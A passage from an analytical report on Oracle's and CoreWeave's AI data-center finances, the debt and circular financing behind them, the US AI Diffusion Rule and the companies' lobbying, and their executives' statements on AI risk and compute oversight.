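Whether OpenAI can pay depends mainly on how fast its revenue grows. If it could spend 40% of revenue on Oracle, it would need $150 billion a year, three times what it has now. It would get there in about 19 months if revenue doubled every year, but at 30% annual growth it would take more than four years, most of the contract. Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely moved in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Investors have covered the gap so far and can continue to for a while.

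When CNBC asked Magouyrk in October 2025 whether OpenAI could pay $60 billion a year, he said "of course" and pointed to how fast its user numbers had grown. This was a weak answer, because most of those users pay nothing. He had a better one a year later. In the summer of 2026, Oracle's GPUs were in use 97.9% of the time. When contracts expired, Oracle rented the GPUs to the same or new customers at prices 20% higher, although most of these GPUs were at least four years old. In a market like that, Oracle could rent any capacity OpenAI gave up to somebody else.

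That protection is weakest when Oracle would most need it. OpenAI is most likely to miss its payments if demand for AI falls short across the industry, and several gigawatts of capacity would then return to the market while other tenants were cutting back.

### CoreWeave's faster and riskier growth

CoreWeave grew from about 10 megawatts to 360 megawatts by the end of 2024, and had about 590 megawatts running in September 2025. Its revenue then grew 168% in a year, so if revenue per megawatt stayed roughly the same, it was running around 1,600 megawatts by autumn 2026.

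CoreWeave's customer base has become less concentrated since Intrator defended the company's dependence on Microsoft. During 2025, OpenAI raised its commitments to $22.4 billion, and Meta signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion. CoreWeave's total backlog reached $132.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

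| | Oracle, quarter to August 2026 | CoreWeave, quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $19.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Net result | $4.8 billion profit | $0.7 billion loss |
| Interest expense | $1.4 billion (7% of revenue) | $0.8 billion, net (23% of revenue) |
| Free cash flow | −$5.4 billion | about −$7.5 billion |
| Contracted backlog | $664 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Revenue forecast for the year | at least $90 billion | $13.0–13.3 billion |
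| Capital spending forecast for the year | $90–95 billion | $37–39 billion |

Oracle plans to spend about as much on construction and equipment this year as it takes in. CoreWeave plans to spend nearly three times its revenue and, unlike Oracle, has no older software business to help pay for it. CoreWeave's interest bill of $846 million a quarter suggests that it owes roughly $34 billion to $42 billion, if its average rate is 8% to 10%.

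CoreWeave's customers now supply part of the money. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, calculated that customers had advanced $2.1 billion in the quarter and that CoreWeave expected $9 billion in prepayments. Investors seemed reassured by the results. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that the share price stopped falling after the company beat expectations and raised its forecast.

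### Does more compute keep paying off?

Intrator begins his case for this spending by claiming that more compute yields better models. In his Senate testimony of May 2025, he described the gains as exponential and cited "scaling laws", the relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and its size, data and compute.

Under the scaling laws themselves, fairly steady improvement requires exponential growth in compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word, and found that it is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes a hundred times the original compute.

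Intrator could reply that customers buy finished work rather than a lower loss. A small improvement in prediction can determine whether a program runs. In 2025, the research group METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, training compute grew about 2.4 times every seven months. So each doubling of task length came with somewhat more than a doubling of compute, and better algorithms.

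On that measure, Intrator is right that capabilities have grown exponentially. Laboratories have also multiplied their compute every year, and somebody has to pay for each increase. The important question for CoreWeave's lenders is whether customers will pay several times more for a model that can do tasks several times as long. The rise in OpenAI's revenue to $50 billion suggests that they have so far.

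His second claim, that supply, not demand, is the limit, has good support for 2026. The higher prices for old GPUs are better evidence than any backlog, because customers are paying them now. But a shortage at today's prices doesn't show how much compute people will want once the planned capacity opens. Much of the demand also comes from laboratories that spend more than they earn, so it depends partly on whether investors keep funding them.

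### Money going in circles

Nvidia sells GPUs to CoreWeave and owns shares in it, and bought another $2 billion of them in January 2026. Nvidia is also a customer. In September 2025 it agreed to pay until 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. OpenAI, another customer, received $350 million of CoreWeave stock as part of its first big contract.

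Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. Outsiders may mistake such sales for independent demand. The companies also become more likely to fail together, since a fall in demand would reduce both Nvidia's sales and the value of its investments.

At a Fortune conference in December 2025, Intrator replied that companies were responding to a "violent change in supply and demand" and that "you do that by working together". His argument has some merit. A chipmaker that wants more data centers has good reason to help build them, and carmakers have long lent money to their customers.

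The size of the sums also supports his case. Lenders and customers must be paying for most of the chips, because Nvidia's $2 billion is only about 5% of what CoreWeave plans to spend in 2026. Nvidia's promise to take unsold capacity probably matters more than its shares in CoreWeave, because it makes CoreWeave a safer borrower and so supports far more than $6.3 billion of debt. OpenAI is part of a larger loop. It raises money from investors including Nvidia and SoftBank and pays it to Oracle and CoreWeave, which use it to buy more of Nvidia's chips. Calling this "working together" doesn't resolve the worry about the loop, which can only last if enough money eventually comes in from people who use AI.

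Ellison responds to talk of a bubble by saying that this money will come. He told analysts in September 2025 that the market for running AI models would be much larger than the market for training them. That is plausible, since a laboratory trains a model once and customers may then use it billions of times. A year later Magouyrk said that demand for servers and data centers had only gone up during his whole career in infrastructure. But Oracle and CoreWeave could both be right about AI and still have borrowed too much, too early. Demand for rail travel rose for decades after Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, yet many of the people who had paid for the tracks lost their money.

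Intrator has also argued that CoreWeave could turn a profit if it stopped expanding. Its third-quarter accounts make this plausible but don't prove it. The company roughly broke even before interest, and stopping would not remove the interest on existing debt, so it would have to improve its result by about $709 million a quarter, or 19% of revenue, in other ways. Some of that would come from sites where it already pays for space and staff but has no paying customer yet. The profit would last only as long as the chips did. CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years, and after that it would have to borrow again to replace them or rent out the old ones at the market price.

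## What do they want from governments, and what do they say about AI risk?

Oracle and CoreWeave can repay their debts only if governments let them build data centers, connect them to the grid and sell computing power abroad. Most of their requests to governments concern one of these three things. Oracle was most outspoken in the winter of 2024–25, when it fought an export rule that would have limited how many AI chips it could install in most of the world.

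### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. The rule extended this requirement to the whole world, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). It would also have introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Those controls covered only models with unpublished weights that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

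Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and about 20 other countries could not buy them at all. Every other country, including Switzerland and India, could buy up to roughly 50,000 top GPUs through 2027, not counting small orders.

A large cloud provider could get around the national caps by applying for trusted-operator status, as a "Universal Validated End User". It then had to accept security requirements, outside audits and limits on where it put its computing power. At most 50% could be outside the United States, at most 25% outside the US and the 18 allies, and at most 7% in any one capped country, such as India.

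### Oracle's case against it

Ken Glueck, the executive vice president who ran Oracle's Washington office, attacked the rule in three blog posts that set out the company's lobbying position. Neither Ellison nor Catz signed the posts, and Glueck doesn't quote either of them, so the arguments are his.

Glueck (2024) argued in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, before the rule was public, that the rule would give China most of the world's AI business. GPUs work in groups, so a country that can't get enough American chips can buy more of the weaker Chinese ones. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game. He cited Huawei as a precedent, since it won much of Africa's telecoms market with cheap, subsidized equipment.

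In January, he also objected to the rule's scope. Banks use GPUs to detect fraud, and hospitals and software companies use them for AI features. None of these uses threatens national security, yet the rule would regulate "nearly all commercial cloud computing globally" (Glueck, 2025, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*).

By February Glueck had the final text. He pointed out that it put Israel in the same group as Yemen, and that Poland and Switzerland had dropped off the list of allies since the draft without explanation. Those criticisms were fair, but he was less fair about the percentages. Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, divided 25% by 7% and concluded that the limits "effectively" shrank 143 countries to three and a half. That is true only if a provider puts the full 7% in each country it enters, and the limits also allowed Oracle to put 1% in each of 25 countries.

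He also said BIS had consulted nobody. The agency took comments until 15 May 2025, but only after issuing the rule, which is a much weaker form of consultation. It gave exporters 120 days to comply (BIS, 2025), twice the time allowed in the draft Glueck had complained about.

Oracle had a lot of money at stake. In October 2024 it had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which was in the capped group.

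### The case for it

The rule's defenders worried first about diversion, since a chip sold to a reseller in Southeast Asia can end up in China. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Glueck replied that GPUs in a cloud provider's data center are "on rails", tied to the system they serve and closely monitored. This is a decent answer for Oracle's own sites, since smugglers mostly use shell companies and resellers, but it doesn't address chips that other firms sell.

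But a Chinese company doesn't need diverted chips if it can rent chips where they are. In 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States, which the export rules allowed. Even good locks and careful inventories don't prevent this, because the customer is using the machines as intended.

Defenders also wanted the largest training runs to stay in the US and allied countries, where governments could protect the models from theft and regulate their developers. The 7% limit was a crude way to do this, but it would have kept any one provider from moving most of its computing power to a region such as the Gulf.

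China had few chips to export to fill the gap at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Glueck's prediction might have come true later, as Chinese production grew, and a country that builds its systems around Huawei's chips won't easily switch back. But the larger number of weaker chips used under Mario's Law would need more electricity, cabling and maintenance.

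At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the government to drop the numerical caps but keep the security standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Oracle's Glueck had attacked both. He said no data center abroad could meet the standards because one required a location under US jurisdiction. Microsoft's proposal would have addressed the loss of markets while still making chips harder to steal.

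### What came after

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It promised a replacement but gave no date or content (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, 2025). But at the same time it issued guidance on chips used to train AI models, on preventing diversion and on Chinese chips (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) warned companies that they now had to check more carefully where their technology went.

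Oracle benefited quickly. Nine days after the announcement, OpenAI, Oracle and partners unveiled a one-gigawatt Stargate campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates had been among the capped countries.

Since then the administration has made chip policy mostly through individual deals and licenses. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved customers in China in return for a 25% cut. Export controls on models, which Glueck had called the most absurd part of the plan, came back in a different form. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. The Diffusion Rule would at least have told developers in advance which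 models it covered.

### Oracle's concession, and who should check the customers

Glueck conceded in his January post that the US "must" control the use of GPUs abroad for developing weapons of mass destruction and for building frontier models that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). This concession got much less attention than his insults. In February he repeated part of it, saying the US should use every lever to stop China from getting American GPUs for new frontier models.

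He also said the government could tell dangerous clusters from harmless ones by how much power they use. The data centers that can train frontier models "draw so much power you can see them from Mars", he wrote, so nobody can hide them. He thought the government should find out what they are, "who controls them, and who the customers are", and regulate only those data centers.

That is close to what supporters of "know your customer" rules want. Banks have to check who their clients are and report suspicious transactions, and several proposals would give cloud providers similar duties:

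- In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It did not finish the rule before Biden left office.
- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made operators of large clusters identify customers who buy enough compute to train a very large model. They would also have needed the ability to shut those customers down.
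- Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed checks only above a high threshold of compute, so that ordinary cloud customers would never notice them.

Egan and Heim's version would address Glueck's complaint about banks and hospitals. But Glueck did not propose any duty to report. He named no threshold or agency, and asked the government to "understand" the big clusters without saying how it would get the information. Oracle clearly has some of that information. Glueck wrote in February, "We know exactly where these GPUs are and how they are being used". If that is right, reporting the largest customers would take Oracle little extra work. The main drawbacks would be commercial, because customers treat their training plans as secrets and some foreign ones might prefer a provider that doesn't report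 to Washington.

His claim about visibility also depends on the size of the cluster. He was thinking of sites with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but about 32,000 Nvidia H100s could reach the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in three months. That assumes each chip runs at perhaps 40% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At CoreWeave's figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 45 megawatts, which is a large data center but not a rare one. A satellite could find the building but couldn't show who is renting the machines or what for, which is the reason for asking the provider.

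### What Intrator asked the Senate for

Intrator testified at the same hearing as Smith, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD. He and CoreWeave, in its written statement, asked for four things.

The first was consistent rules across the country. CoreWeave warned in its statement that states might define the same AI activity differently, which would force companies to design different products for different places. Intrator told the senators that a provider could make an enormous investment and then find it "trapped" in a state whose laws prevent its full use. He has a point about laws like SB 1047, which would have regulated the cluster itself. His argument is weaker for most state AI laws, which govern how companies develop or use a model, because a data center in one state can serve customers in all the others.

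He also wanted more power and faster permits. Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to a federal study that CoreWeave cited. Intrator called permitting "excruciating". When Senator Cynthia Lummis asked for specifics he gave few and offered to follow up, whereas Smith had already named a federal wetlands permit that often takes 18 to 24 months. In his written answers a few weeks later, Intrator said CoreWeave did not expect construction delays. (It did run into one that autumn, when a developer delivered a site late and CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast.)

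He wanted export controls aimed at specific threats. He welcomed the end of the Diffusion Rule, mainly because companies had had too little say in it. But he wrote that controls should limit China's access to vital AI technology, and that American AI should go to allies and like-minded nations "that commit to security and technology frameworks". This is closer to Microsoft's position than to Glueck's.

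Finally, he asked for more partnerships between companies, universities and government, such as the New Jersey AI Hub, to which CoreWeave, Microsoft, Princeton University and the state's development agency are committing over $72 million. In his written answers, he explained that CoreWeave prefers large, long contracts because they reduce its financial risk, and that this "leads us to deprioritize shorter-term and smaller-value contracts". Academic researchers therefore get low priority. He suggested that the government pool their demand so that they could buy like a large customer. That would help CoreWeave too, but it is a sensible idea and would matter to anyone who wants to study large models outside the companies that build them.

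### Did he want government to stay out of the way?

Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the US needs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set AI standards. Intrator said "Yes", as did Su and Smith. Altman said he didn't think so, but that it could be helpful.

The difference is smaller than it sounds, because NIST writes technical standards and has no power to punish anyone who ignores them. Intrator liked standards because they give everyone "a common vocabulary which allows for acceleration", not because they would restrain anyone. When Senator Jacky Rosen later asked about cybersecurity standards for large models and the infrastructure they run on, he supported voluntary ones, preferably led by industry. Altman sent the committee a list of useful things NIST could do, including finding better ways to measure what models can do.

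Intrator wanted a fairly active government, one that would put public money into training workers, help with power lines and set national rules that stay the same long enough for companies to build under them. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and Altman both called for a "light touch", but Intrator never used the phrase, and CoreWeave's statement twice says that reforms should maintain "appropriate oversight".

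But he didn't say what the oversight should consist of. When Cruz asked about a ten-year pause on state AI laws or some other way for federal law to override them, Intrator agreed with Altman and Su, who had just endorsed a single federal approach. Without a federal law to replace the state ones, such a pause would leave much of AI with no specific rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a version of the pause from a budget bill.

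### Lobbying and donations

Companies must report how much they spend on lobbying in Washington and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they took. Glueck's posts therefore reveal more about Oracle's aims than its filings can. CoreWeave also works through a trade group, the Data Center Coalition, and referred the senators to the group's proposals on permits and energy.

Ellison, a major Republican donor, gave more than $30 million between 2020 and 2022 to a group supporting Senator Tim Scott, who since January 2025 has chaired the committee that oversees export controls. The gifts came before the Diffusion Rule existed, and nothing suggests they were related to chips. Catz worked on Trump's transition team in 2016 while running Oracle. These ties probably helped Oracle get its views heard, but much of the industry opposed the rule, as did Cruz and Cantwell, so Trump had plenty of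 other reasons to drop it.

### Loss of control, misuse and slowing down

Glueck's remark about AGI sounds like a worry about catastrophic risk, but he doesn't say why such a model would be dangerous. In context, he seems to fear that China will build it, rather than that nobody will be able to control it. He was skeptical about misuse. In December 2024 he cited a study by the research institute RAND, which found that the models of the time gave no meaningful help to someone planning a biological attack, though he allowed that later ones might. "Reading a recipe is not the same as baking a cake", he wrote. That evidence was soon out of date, and in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

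Catz has endorsed more policy recommendations than any of the others. She was one of 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report in 2021 urged the US to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Because the report was a joint text, it shows what she was willing to endorse but not how worried she is about AI.

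In September 2024 Ellison told analysts that a handful of companies, and perhaps one country, would fight for technical supremacy in AI for at least five years and probably ten. He said he saw no slowdown coming. He was forecasting demand for Oracle's services and didn't say whether a slowdown would be good.

At the Senate hearing, Cruz asked what should replace the Diffusion Rule. Smith said the replacement should stop people from using models to create a pandemic or a nuclear weapon, while Intrator said only that national security was "paramount". When Senator Brian Schatz asked in writing about the greatest threat from China's use of AI, Intrator named military uses and China's growing influence over other countries' AI, but did not mention loss of control.

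In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signers were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The signers Nolan lists include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but nobody from Oracle or CoreWeave. Their absence means little, since the statement came from people who work at laboratories.

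We found no statement from Ellison, Catz, Magouyrk, Sicilia or Intrator on "Pacing the Frontier", the debate about extinction risk that autumn or the AI bills before Congress in December 2026. They may still have views on these subjects, and may have stated them somewhere less prominent.

Oracle's and CoreWeave's cooperation would be valuable if governments ever slowed AI development. Each laboratory would want proof that its rivals had slowed down too, and the providers' records could supply some of it. The two companies would lose business if a slowdown capped the size of training runs, but perhaps less than expected. People would keep using existing models, and Ellison expects most of the demand to come from that use anyway.
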